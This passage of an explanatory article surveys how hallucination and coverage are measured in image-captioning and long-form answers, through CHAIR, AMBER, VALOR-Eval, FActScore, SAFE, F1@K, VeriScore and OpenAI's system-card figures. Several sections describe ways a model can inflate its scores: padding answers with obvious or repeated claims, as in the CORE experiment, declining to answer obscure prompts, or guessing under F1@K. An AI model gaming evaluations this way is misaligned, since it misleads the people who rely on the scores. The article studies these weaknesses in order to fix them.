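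The trade-off between hallucination and coverage differs between models, and a better model can improve on both. CogVLM matched Qwen-VL's response-level hallucination rate, and its coverage was eight percentage points higher. mPLUG-Owl had the most errors of the nine models and some of the lowest coverage.

AMBER's headline score does not include coverage. It is the average of 1 − CHAIR and an F1 from a separate set of yes-or-no questions. Qwen-VL came second overall, although it had the lowest coverage of all nine models.

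Coverage is most useful for checking whether a method that reduces hallucination also makes the model say less. Han and colleagues had models write several descriptions of an image and then answer yes-or-no questions about whether the objects they had mentioned were in it. They trained each model to prefer descriptions that mentioned fewer objects it had said were absent. This could favor short descriptions, since they mention fewer objects.

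On Object HalBench, the method cut LLaVA-1.5's response-level hallucination rate from 53.6% to 4.7% and its object-level rate from 25.2% to 2.6%. A model can also lower these rates simply by becoming more cautious. On AMBER, however, LLaVA-1.5's response-level rate fell from 36.4% to 10.3% while coverage slipped only from 51.4% to 50.2%, so most of the improvement was real. LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model, lost more coverage, dropping from 63.1% to 59.7% as its response-level rate fell from 49.5% to 32.4%.

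Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, tested six methods that change how a model selects words, without retraining it. On LLaVA-NeXT, settings with fewer hallucinations tended to produce less complete descriptions, a pattern they call "risk suppression". The correlation between the response-level hallucination rate and completeness was 0.73 on CHAIR and 0.70 on AMBER. Two of the methods made descriptions more complete but also raised hallucination.

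With six methods and the unmodified model, each correlation seems to rest on only seven points, which is too few to rule out chance. Two methods, CAAC and CEI, were exceptions that reduced hallucination on CHAIR without lowering recall, though Fazli and some of the same colleagues developed both. No method both reduced hallucination and made the descriptions more complete.

### VALOR-Eval's paired scores

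*VALOR-EVAL* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extends the paired approach to attributes and relations. Its 211 images show unusual combinations, such as one object without another that it usually appears with, because models tend to mention the missing object anyway. GPT-4 extracts the objects, attributes or relations from a description and matches them to human annotations by meaning, without a fixed word list.

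The two scores are:

Faithfulness = features in the description with an exact or broader match / all features in the description

Coverage = annotated features with an exact match / all annotated features

Exact matches include synonyms. A broader match is a vaguer term for something in the image, such as "red clothes" for a red dress. Broader matches count toward faithfulness but not coverage, so vague wording can keep a model's faithfulness score high without raising its coverage score, which measures completeness.

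Averaged over all categories, Emu2 had the highest faithfulness of the ten models tested, 75.0%, and the lowest coverage, 8.1%. GPT-4V had the highest coverage, 28.0%, but the second-lowest faithfulness, 54.6%. For objects alone, Emu2 had 94.2% faithfulness and 14.1% coverage, so it left out about six of every seven objects, while GPT-4V had 61.6% faithfulness and 38.8% coverage. Emu2 would rank first by faithfulness alone, but combining the two object scores in an F1 gives it about 25%, compared with 48% for GPT-4V.

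GPT-4V's result is surprising because it had the lowest object-level rate on AMBER. The unusual images explain little of the difference, as its faithfulness for objects was only 2.5 percentage points higher on randomly chosen images. The way of matching objects probably matters more. Qiu and colleagues scored descriptions of 20 COCO images both with CHAIR's word list and with their own method:

| Model | Faithfulness, CHAIR's word list | Faithfulness, GPT-4 matching |
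|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4V | 79.3% | 69.7% |

CHAIR's word list and GPT-4 matching rank the models in opposite order. Qiu and colleagues found that CHAIR's list identified only 6% of the objects that GPT-4V invented, after a penalty for false alarms, while GPT-4 matching identified 82%. The sample is small, but the direction of the result makes sense because a model with a large vocabulary can make many mistakes with words that are not on the list.

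VALOR-Eval's scores correlated strongly with human judgments, at 0.78 to 0.99 depending on the category, but the comparison used only InstructBLIP's descriptions. It is less clear how well GPT-4 grades longer and more varied descriptions, including those by the related model GPT-4V.

### Does detail itself cause errors?

Models that give more detail often make more mistakes, but this doesn't show that detail causes them. Feng, Tang and colleagues argue in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) that part of the link comes from faulty measurement. They had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 COCO images, then manually checked the hallucinations that CHAIR flagged and found that more than 55% were false positives.

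CHAIR had either flagged a word without accounting for its context, such as "car" in a statement that there were no cars, or penalized a real object missing from the reference, such as a laptop's keyboard. Both errors become more common as descriptions get more detailed. Removing 55% of the flagged objects would lower a CHAIRi of 15%, which is typical for LLaVA-1.5, to below 7%. The corrected figure would still exclude hallucinations outside CHAIR's vocabulary.

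Feng and colleagues also found that models mention smaller objects later in a caption. Errors may therefore rise toward the end of a description partly because the objects are harder, rather than because of length. But earlier text can mislead a model too. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrote that there were several people in a scene and then counted five. When the researchers hid the first sentence from the model, it counted four.

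To reduce this influence, they had models generate short facts about different parts of the image in parallel and then combine them into a caption. They scored the captions with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP-Recall measures how well the caption accounts for the labeled regions of the image, and CLIP-Precision measures how well those regions account for the caption.

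For LLaVA-1.5, recall rose from 26.07 to 26.48 and precision from 28.78 to 28.87. For MiniGPT-4, recall rose from 26.20 to 27.08 and precision fell from 26.26 to 26.10. These results are consistent with added detail and little or no loss of accuracy, but the changes are tiny, and the scores can't be read as shares of correct or missing objects. The manual check of CHAIR is the stronger part of the study.

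Training a model to write more detailed descriptions can increase hallucination if the model can't perceive that much detail in an image. Yu and colleagues trained RLHF-V further on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, and it learned to write at GPT-4V's level of detail without gaining GPT-4V's ability to recognize what is in an image. It mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its responses with any error rose from 55.5% to 75.3%, and the share with an object error rose from 21.9% to 45.2%.

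*Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* offers a more direct test because it varies the balance between precision and recall without retraining the model. LLaVA-1.5 proposes 30 versions of the next sentence, two scoring systems rate each version, and the model continues from the best one. One system is a model trained to prefer text without hallucinations. The other uses an object detector to estimate how many of the objects in the image the text mentions. The combined score is:

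Score = w × hallucination score + (1 − w) × recall score

The hallucination score is higher for text with fewer hallucinations, so a weight of w = 1 considers only accuracy and w = 0 only recall. The results on COCO, in percent, were:

| Setting | Object-level rate | Response-level rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 | 15.1 | 48.9 | 81.3 |
| w = 1 | 4.5 | 18.2 | 76.0 |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 78.6 |
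| w = 0.25 | 7.7 | 32.6 | 81.6 |
| w = 0 | 24.2 | 73.4 | 85.2 |

Lowering w raises both recall and the object-level hallucination rate, but the last gains in recall add far more hallucination. Going from w = 1 to w = 0.25 raises recall by 5.5 percentage points and the object-level rate by 3.1. Going from w = 0.25 to w = 0 raises recall by only 3.7 points but the object-level rate by 16.5.

The comparison with ordinary LLaVA-1.5 is the best evidence that detail need not cause errors. At w = 0.25, the model's recall was slightly higher and its captions were 17% longer, yet its object-level hallucination rate was about half as high. The improvement required more computation. With 30 candidates, a caption took 14.8 seconds at w = 1, compared with 1.4 seconds for ordinary LLaVA-1.5. Using more candidates improved both precision and recall, so the trade-off applies to a given amount of computation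 and can shift with more computation.

On AMBER, the same setting of w = 0.25 raised coverage from 49.3% to 63.8% and lowered the object-level rate from 7.6% to 6.5%, but it also raised the response-level rate from 31.8% to 37.7%. Someone who looked only at the response-level rate would conclude that the model had gotten worse.

The range was narrower for Llama-3.2-Vision, a newer model. As w fell from 1 to 0, its object-level hallucination rate on COCO rose from 4.4% to 6.9% and its recall rose from 69.5% to 74.1%. It may have less room to improve because its initial hallucination rate is lower, at 5.8%. The researchers also used a setting that makes its candidate sentences more alike, which gives the scoring systems less variety to choose from.

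## FActScore and LongFact for claims in long answers

Researchers who measure hallucination in long text usually split the answer into claims and look for evidence on each one, because there is no list of everything that a text such as a biography should contain. FActScore (2023) established this approach with biographies, and LongFact (2024) extended it to questions on 38 topics. AI companies still use both sets of prompts to test new models.

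FActScore measures only precision. LongFact proposed a score called F1@K, which adds a rough form of recall, and several later papers try to improve on it.

### The FActScore formula

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked models for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, some famous and some obscure. They scored individual claims because a single sentence can contain both supported and unsupported ones. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences contained both kinds. For example, the hypothetical sentence "Ana Ruiz is a Chilean chemist from Valparaíso" makes three claims, about nationality, profession and home town. If Wikipedia confirms the first two but names Santiago as her home town, two of the three claims count as supported.

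The score has two steps:

Score of a response = claims that the source supports / all claims in the response

FActScore = average score of the responses in which the model does not abstain

FActScore gives every claim equal weight within its response and every response equal weight in the average. Min and colleagues also assume that the source does not contradict itself and that whether it supports a claim is not debatable. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting those conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same assumptions.

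The first tests covered InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two OpenAI models from 2022, and PerplexityAI, which combined a language model with a search engine. The scores in the last two rows of the table are recalculated from the paper's label counts.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per response | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
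| If abstentions scored zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| If irrelevant claims did not count | about 49% | about 65% | about 85% |

ChatGPT's lead over InstructGPT is 16 percentage points under the official formula but 8 if abstentions score zero. A model can raise its official score by declining to write about obscure people. Doing so could raise ChatGPT's score considerably, since it fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest.

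Irrelevant claims stay in the denominator, so they lower the score as much as false ones. Some depend on an earlier unsupported claim. Others have nothing to do with the person, which happened often with PerplexityAI because it copied unrelated search results.

The formula does not penalize short answers, but Ecosyste.ms' *FActScore* (2023), a copy of the documentation for Min and colleagues' program, explains that by default the program lowers the score of any response with fewer than ten claims, or about two sentences. The program also does not detect abstentions unless the user turns that option on. Two papers that report a "FActScore" may therefore have calculated it differently. Even with the penalty for short answers, the models in the table, which made 26 to 41 claims per biography, could have left out more than half of them without lowering their scores this way.

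Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of prompts answered and the number of claims alongside the score, and two open models from 2023 show why. According to Ecosyste.ms, Alpaca 65B scored 55.6%, answered every prompt and made 17 claims per response. Vicuna 13B scored 46.6% and answered 77% of the prompts, but it made 51 claims per response. These figures work out to about 10 supported and 8 unsupported claims per prompt for Alpaca, and about 18 supported and 21 unsupported for Vicuna.

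### Human labels and automatic estimates

For the human scores, InstructGPT generated a list of claims from each biography, and annotators corrected it. Other annotators then used English Wikipedia to label every claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Annotation cost $4 per biography. For a tenth of the data, two people labeled the same claims and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which model wrote the biography.

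Unsupported claims are often false, but not always. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI. A single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Wikipedia would probably have mentioned another seven if they were true, such as the claim that Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities. Five were subjective, often because the model had repeated an opinion from Wikipedia as if it were a fact. Four were marked unsupported because of a fault in the annotation or in Wikipedia, and one was irrelevant.

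The automatic version of FActScore retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a judge model whether each claim is true. Min and colleagues recommend two variants. The first uses ChatGPT as the judge. The second uses a small Llama model and a statistical test that hides each word of the claim and estimates how likely that word is. This variant accepts a claim only if both the Llama model and the test accept it.

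| Model that wrote the biographies | Human score | ChatGPT as judge | Llama and word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 61.6% |

The paper's headline error of less than two percentage points comes from using the better variant for each model, and a researcher testing a new model does not know which variant that is. Each variant is off by at least five points for one of the three models, though both variants rank the models correctly.

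Comparing averages is also a lenient test, because wrongly accepted claims cancel out wrongly rejected ones. Tossing a coin for every claim would give a score of about 50%, within 7.5 points of the score human annotators gave InstructGPT. ChatGPT was the more accurate evaluator of individual claims, but most of its errors were accepting unsupported claims, so it overestimated the overall score.

Scores from the two variants have a correlation of 0.99 across a dozen models, but the variants can rank models with similar scores differently. With ChatGPT as the judge, GPT-4 scored 73.1% and ChatGPT 71.6%. With the Llama variant, GPT-4 scored 59.9% and ChatGPT 60.4%.

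### Trivial, repeated and irrelevant claims

A length penalty stops a model from getting a perfect score with a single safe fact, but the model can still pad its answer with claims that are almost certain to be true.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how far padding can raise the score. They trained two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of obvious statements or to repeat easy facts in different words. They developed a filter, also called CORE, to remove such claims before fact-checking.

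| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated claims | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 learned very little about most people, yet its biographies with obvious claims scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't work as well for GPT-2, probably because a model must have learned at least one fact about a person before it can repeat it.

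CORE uses a language-processing model to find pairs of claims in which one implies the other, and it keeps at most one claim from each pair. To choose between them, it gives each claim a weight:

Weight = −log P(claim, given an obvious statement about the subject)

The obvious statements include "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A claim's weight is the negative natural logarithm of its probability given such a statement, so a claim with a 90% chance of being true has a weight of about 0.1, and one with a 1% chance has a weight of 4.6. CORE selects the compatible set of claims with the highest total weight and drops claims that the obvious statements already imply. The checker verifies only the remaining claims.

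The weights also make it harder for a model to raise its score by listing alternatives. Suppose a model writes that a coin landed heads and tails. If the checker splits this into two claims, one of them is true. CORE keeps the combined claim, which is false.

CORE still measures only precision, so a biography with one surprising and correct claim would score 100%. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that other tricks may evade it.

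A claim can be informative and true without answering the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives the example of a model that was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. The model replied that it had no information about him, then described the work of garden designers in general and named several famous ones. The checker found support for at least 93% of the claims. Roughly two fifths of the long biographies in the study contained true but irrelevant claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and 11 to 15 for more general questions. The true effect is probably smaller, because two of the researchers checked the filter and found that it was right about only 55% of the claims it removed.

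### LongFact and its checker, SAFE

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended testing beyond biographies in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write the 2,280 prompts in LongFact, half about objects and half about concepts. One prompt is a request for an overview of the International Monetary Fund, and another is about the ghost orchid. They wanted specific and niche subjects because models make more mistakes about these.

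Their checker is called SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. It uses a language model for four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. Decide whether each claim is relevant to the prompt, and set aside those that are not.
4. Send a series of queries to Google about each remaining claim, and label it as supported or not supported.

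Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with the human labels for 16,011 claims from the FActScore biographies. The labels agreed on 72.0% of the claims and differed on nearly 4,500. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, they found that SAFE was right in 76. They also report that SAFE was right four times as often as the human annotators, which implies that the human label was right in about 19. The 95% margin of error on the 76% is about eight percentage points.

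If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, these figures would put SAFE's accuracy at about 93% and the annotators' at about 77%. Both are upper estimates, since SAFE and an annotator can make the same mistake. Zhao and colleagues got a lower figure for SAFE when they had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies. SAFE matched the majority verdict on 84.5% of the claims, and FActScore's automatic method matched it on 70.0%.

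The result is weaker evidence that SAFE is better than people at checking facts. The FActScore annotators had to decide whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE could search the web. If a claim was true but missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who followed the instructions would still have given it a label that looked wrong in the comparison. SAFE's advantage may therefore come partly from access to more evidence.

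SAFE was more than 20 times cheaper than the human annotators, but it is still slow. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it took 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per response, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore's method. Their own checker searches Wikipedia first and sends a single Google query only if it finds no support there. It took about 7 minutes, cost $0.07 per response and agreed with the three people on 89.3% of the claims. SAFE runs five searches per claim, but they found that the extra searches often returned duplicates or distracting material.

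Researchers also disagree about SAFE's relevance step. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that the step discards claims worth checking. Zhao and colleagues left it out because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in GPT-4o's answers. Their observation does not necessarily conflict with the garden designer example, which came from a much smaller model that knew nothing about the person. A relevance check matters most when the model is weak or the subject is obscure.

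### What a longer answer adds

Wei and colleagues noticed that precision declined in longer outputs but, according to Zhao and colleagues, did not study this systematically. Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length using GPT-4o. Precision for biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For 140 subjects from LongFact's concept prompts, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Longer answers still contain many more correct claims. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography has 4.8 times as many supported claims as a 100-word one, and 8.6 times as many unsupported ones. The additional 400 words would be less reliable than the first 100, but about 89.5% of their claims would be correct, or about 96.6% for the LongFact subjects.

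Length itself does not seem to reduce precision. In another experiment, GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life and then wrote 200 words about their career. When the early-life section grew from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the model runs out of reliable facts.

### F1@K

Whether the added claims are worth the added errors depends on how much detail the reader wants. Wei and colleagues proposed F1@K to take this into account. The researcher chooses K, the number of supported claims that an answer should ideally contain. With S supported claims and N unsupported ones, the formulas are:

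Precision = S / (S + N)

Recall = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose that answer A makes 32 claims, of which 30 are supported, and answer B makes 80, of which 64 are supported.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K = 64 | F1@64 | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

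Answer A has the higher F1@K if the reader wants 20 facts (K = 20), and answer B does if the reader wants 64. The ranking changes between K = 35 and K = 36. Because the better answer depends on K, an F1@K score means little without the value of K.

For an answer with fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K)

A high K can favor models that guess. Until an answer has K supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if the claim's chance of being correct is more than half the current score. At K = 64, answer A scores 0.625, so adding any claim with more than a 31% chance of being correct raises its expected score. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall cannot rise further, and a new claim helps only if it is more likely to be correct than the average claim already there.

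F1@K also treats abstentions differently from FActScore. It gives "I don't know" a score of zero because the answer has no supported claims. A page of false statements also scores zero, so F1@K doesn't penalize a model for making up an answer instead of abstaining when it lacks reliable information.

Wei and colleagues report that the ranking of models is relatively stable when K is large enough. This is probably because, in the simplified formula, the denominator is nearly the same for every answer when K is much larger than the number of claims in any of them. The score then depends almost entirely on S, the number of supported claims, and precision hardly matters.

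Many researchers avoid choosing K by hand. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compare, calculated separately for each type of question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which gives a lower K. In both cases, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows that this effect can be large. When the pool included several models that answered in a word or two, the median for biographies was 5, and an ordinary Llama model scored 0.442. The same responses scored 0.331 when the pool contained a single model, which raised the median to 29.

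The six models in that test stayed in the same order, which supports comparisons within a paper. Small differences are less reliable. Raising K for biographies from 20 to 23 eliminated the only significant improvement in F1@K.

Setting K to the median can also penalize short answers that are adequate. Song and colleagues give the example of FreshQA, where most questions need only brief answers and a concise model loses recall if the others add background information. They also tested two versions of GPT-3.5. The June 2023 version wrote about 16 sentences per response and had an average score of 56.0%, while the November version wrote about 9 and scored 43.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to lower recall, which may only reflect more concise answers.

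### VeriScore and claims worth checking

Song and colleagues object mainly that FActScore and SAFE extract claims from everything in an answer, including advice, opinions, personal stories and comparisons. In their tests, SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". From one sentence about a museum in Napoleon's former house, it produced four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. Because of this overlap, a single fact or error can count several times.

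The VeriScore metric extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbors, so it can replace pronouns with names without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and combines precision and recall into an F1@K score. Later researchers have also used VeriScore as a reward in training.

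VeriScore's extractor adjusts to the type of text. It found 2.3 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of nonfiction books but only 0.03 in creative stories. Three people compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments, or 93%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money, and that step might have removed some of the pointless claims.

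Search results can be inconclusive even for verifiable claims. When people checked 320 such claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted, and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts the last two groups as unsupported, but only 9 of these 144 claims conflicted with the evidence. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people knew of tigers from stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The claim may be true, but the search results did not mention the animals and the period together.

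In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it probably underestimates precision. The claims it extracts also vary from run to run. Fewer than half of the responses produced identical lists of claims when scored twice.

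VeriScore improves the numerator and denominator of precision, but its recall still depends only on the number of supported claims, not on their importance. Min and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short biography of Mary I of England. The biography is accurate and explains that she lost her place in the line of succession when her father annulled his marriage, but it omits how she regained that place and became queen. With F1@K, adding a minor detail about her childhood would make up for this omission.

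### Recall against a list of facts

Measuring omissions properly requires a list of what the answer should contain. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), models explain pit-stop decisions in motor races from structured data, so the researchers can list every fact that mattered and count how many each explanation includes. But for most questions, someone has to write the list or collect it from other sources.

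*LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) assumes that a reference answer is available and focuses on matching it to the model's answer. Recall is the share of the reference facts that the model's answer covers, and the difficulty is deciding what counts as covered. In the paper's example, a question asks which directors influenced European cinema between 1930 and 1970. The model's answer calls Federico Fellini by his nickname, Il Maestro, so a program that matches words would miss him. Such a program might also mistake the answer's "Bergman Jr." for Ingmar Bergman. Jean-Luc Godard's name appears, but only as an influence on another director.

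LongRecall first splits the reference answer and the model's answer into facts at the same level of detail. For each reference fact, it finds the most similar statements in the model's answer, first by wording and, if that fails, by meaning. A language model then judges whether these statements, alone or together, imply the reference fact. Judge models can overlook details or match the wrong passages when they compare two long texts at once, so giving them a few statements at a time should help. Ardestani and colleagues report that, on three sets of questions, their method measured recall considerably more accurately than word matching or a single prompt to a judge model.

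Unlike F1@K, LongRecall gives no credit for facts that are not in the reference. Its results therefore depend on how good the reference is. One of the three sets, ExpertQA, includes expert ratings of each claim's relevance and correctness, and Ardestani and colleagues keep only the claims with good ratings. This filters out unimportant facts, but the recall score weights the remaining ones equally.

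Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build the list automatically and rank the facts by importance. Their system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, or how central it is to the topic. The researchers combine the ratings as follows:

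Importance = α × (relevance − 1) / 4 + β × (salience − 1) / 4

Weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all reference facts

The constants α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Suppose both equal 1 and the list for Marie Curie has three facts. Her two Nobel Prizes get 5 for relevance and 5 for salience, which makes their importance 2. Her studies at the Sorbonne get 3 and 2, for an importance of 0.75, and her fondness for cycling gets 2 and 1, for 0.25. An answer that mentions only the prizes has an ordinary recall of 33% but a weighted recall of 67%. These figures are reversed for an answer that mentions only the Sorbonne and cycling.

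Jafari and colleagues tested six models on the FActScore biographies and on 200 prompts each from LongFact and a third collection, LongForm. The models are small or date from 2025 or earlier. The LongFact results give equal weight to every fact. F1 can be lower than both precision and recall because it is averaged over individual responses.

| Model | Claims per reference fact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
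|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 35.9% | 30.3% | 28.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.6 | 35.5% | 37.9% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7 | 34.4% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2 | 38.6% | 42.6% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 36.5% | 34.7% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8.1 | 28.6% | 44.4% | 30.4% |

The paper concludes that models do much better on precision than on recall. This was true of every model on the biographies and on LongForm, where recall never rose above 11%. On LongFact, however, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

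The very low scores probably reflect the reference material as much as the models. On the biographies, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 13.3%, while the much older InstructGPT got 42.5% from human annotators for the same 183 people. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be three times worse. Jafari and colleagues check claims only against the passages their system retrieves, and most of the claims that failed were simply missing from those passages. Recall may also be too low, because the model that extracts reference facts is prompted to look for new insights or something unusual and to avoid general statements. A sensible short biography would leave out many such facts.

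Comparisons between the models are more informative than the absolute numbers. Gemini wrote by far the longest answers on LongFact and had the highest recall but the lowest precision. It made about 21 more claims per answer than GPT-4o-mini, and its recall was 1.8 percentage points higher and its precision 10 points lower. Among the other five models, longer answers did not consistently go with higher recall or lower precision. On the biographies, Llama-3.1-8B made more claims than GPT-4o-mini but covered 5.0% of the reference facts, compared with 9.1% for GPT-4o-mini.

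Jafari and colleagues conclude that a longer answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for better factuality. They compare different models, so their results mix the effect of length with differences in knowledge. Their conclusion does not contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that the same model becomes less precise when it writes more.

To study importance, Jafari and colleagues compared recall for the top-ranked fact, the top five and the whole list instead of using the weighted formula. Models covered the most important facts better than the full list. Unweighted recall can therefore make an answer look less complete than it would seem to a reader who mainly wants the essentials. The salience rating alone worked about as well as the combined score for identifying the one fact models were most likely to mention, but the relevance rating mattered more for the longer list.

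## Everyday conversations and hard questions

OpenAI found factual errors in 4.5% of the claims that its 2025 reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, made in response to typical ChatGPT prompts. On HalluHard, a benchmark of difficult questions, the same model had an average hallucination rate of 64.8%. In both tests, an AI judge searched the web for evidence, much as SAFE does. The tests use different prompts and define errors differently. They also differ in whether the tested model could search the web and whether the rate is based on claims or whole responses.

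### OpenAI's test on typical prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test on prompts chosen to represent real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access reads each response and identifies minor and major factual errors. OpenAI calculates two rates:

Claim-level rate = claims with a minor or major error / all factual claims

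Response-level rate = responses with at least one major error / all responses

A chart in the card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also shows the average number of correct claims per response. It covers the fast model gpt-5-main and its predecessor, GPT-4o, as well as gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, and its predecessor, o3. The last column of the table is calculated from the other columns.

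| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost the same, which is unusual for responses with about 7.5 claims each. If its errors were independent and every error counted, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one error. The response-level rate is much lower because it excludes minor errors, and perhaps also because the errors cluster in a few responses.

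To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. That is low, since someone who called every claim correct would agree with the grader on 87% of o3's claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Wei and colleagues made the same argument for SAFE. The sample may also have contained an unusually large share of claims that the grader had flagged, which would lower the agreement. In either case, the differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact rates, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes with each model.

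### Correct claims per response

The count of correct claims helps show whether a model has lowered its error rate by saying less. If o3 had cut every response to one safe claim, both of its error rates could have fallen to zero, but its count would have dropped from 7.7 to 1.

Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made about 70% fewer wrong claims per response and only 6% fewer correct ones. The trade-off was worse for gpt-5-main, which made 38% fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o and 13% fewer correct ones.

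The second change, from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, could come entirely from leaving claims out. Gpt-5-main made about 1.3 fewer claims per response, of which 0.4 were wrong and 0.9 were right. GPT-4o could have matched its numbers by dropping claims that had a 30% chance of being wrong. To match gpt-5-thinking in this way, o3 would have had to drop claims that were wrong 61% of the time, which would require it to be much better at recognizing its own errors. Better knowledge or better use of web search probably explains at least part of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3.

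The count of correct claims weights them all equally, so it can't show whether the missing ones mattered to the user. But it is easy to calculate and doesn't require a list of what each response should contain.

### The same model on public test prompts

OpenAI also used the prompts from LongFact and FActScore. Here o3 was the grader. It listed the factual claims relevant to the prompt, then checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and marked each one true, false or unsure. Two more charts in the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, give the claim-level error rates:

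| Model | Browsing | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| o3 | On | 4.5% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| o3 | Off | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |

In this test, o3 graded its own answers. If it tended to accept its own mistakes, its true error rates would be higher than measured, and gpt-5-thinking's advantage would be larger.

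With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking made errors in at most 1.0% of its claims on these prompts, compared with 4.5% on everyday ChatGPT prompts. The rate may be higher on everyday prompts because they include more questions about recent events or personal circumstances, for which good evidence is harder to find. The graders' instructions also differed, and only the grader for everyday prompts looked separately for minor errors.

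On SimpleQA, without web access, the same model answered 40% of the questions wrong and 55% right. A model writing an overview of a broad subject can choose facts it knows well, while a short factual question requires one particular fact. The rates in this document range from 0.7% to 40% for a single model.

### How OpenAI's measure has changed

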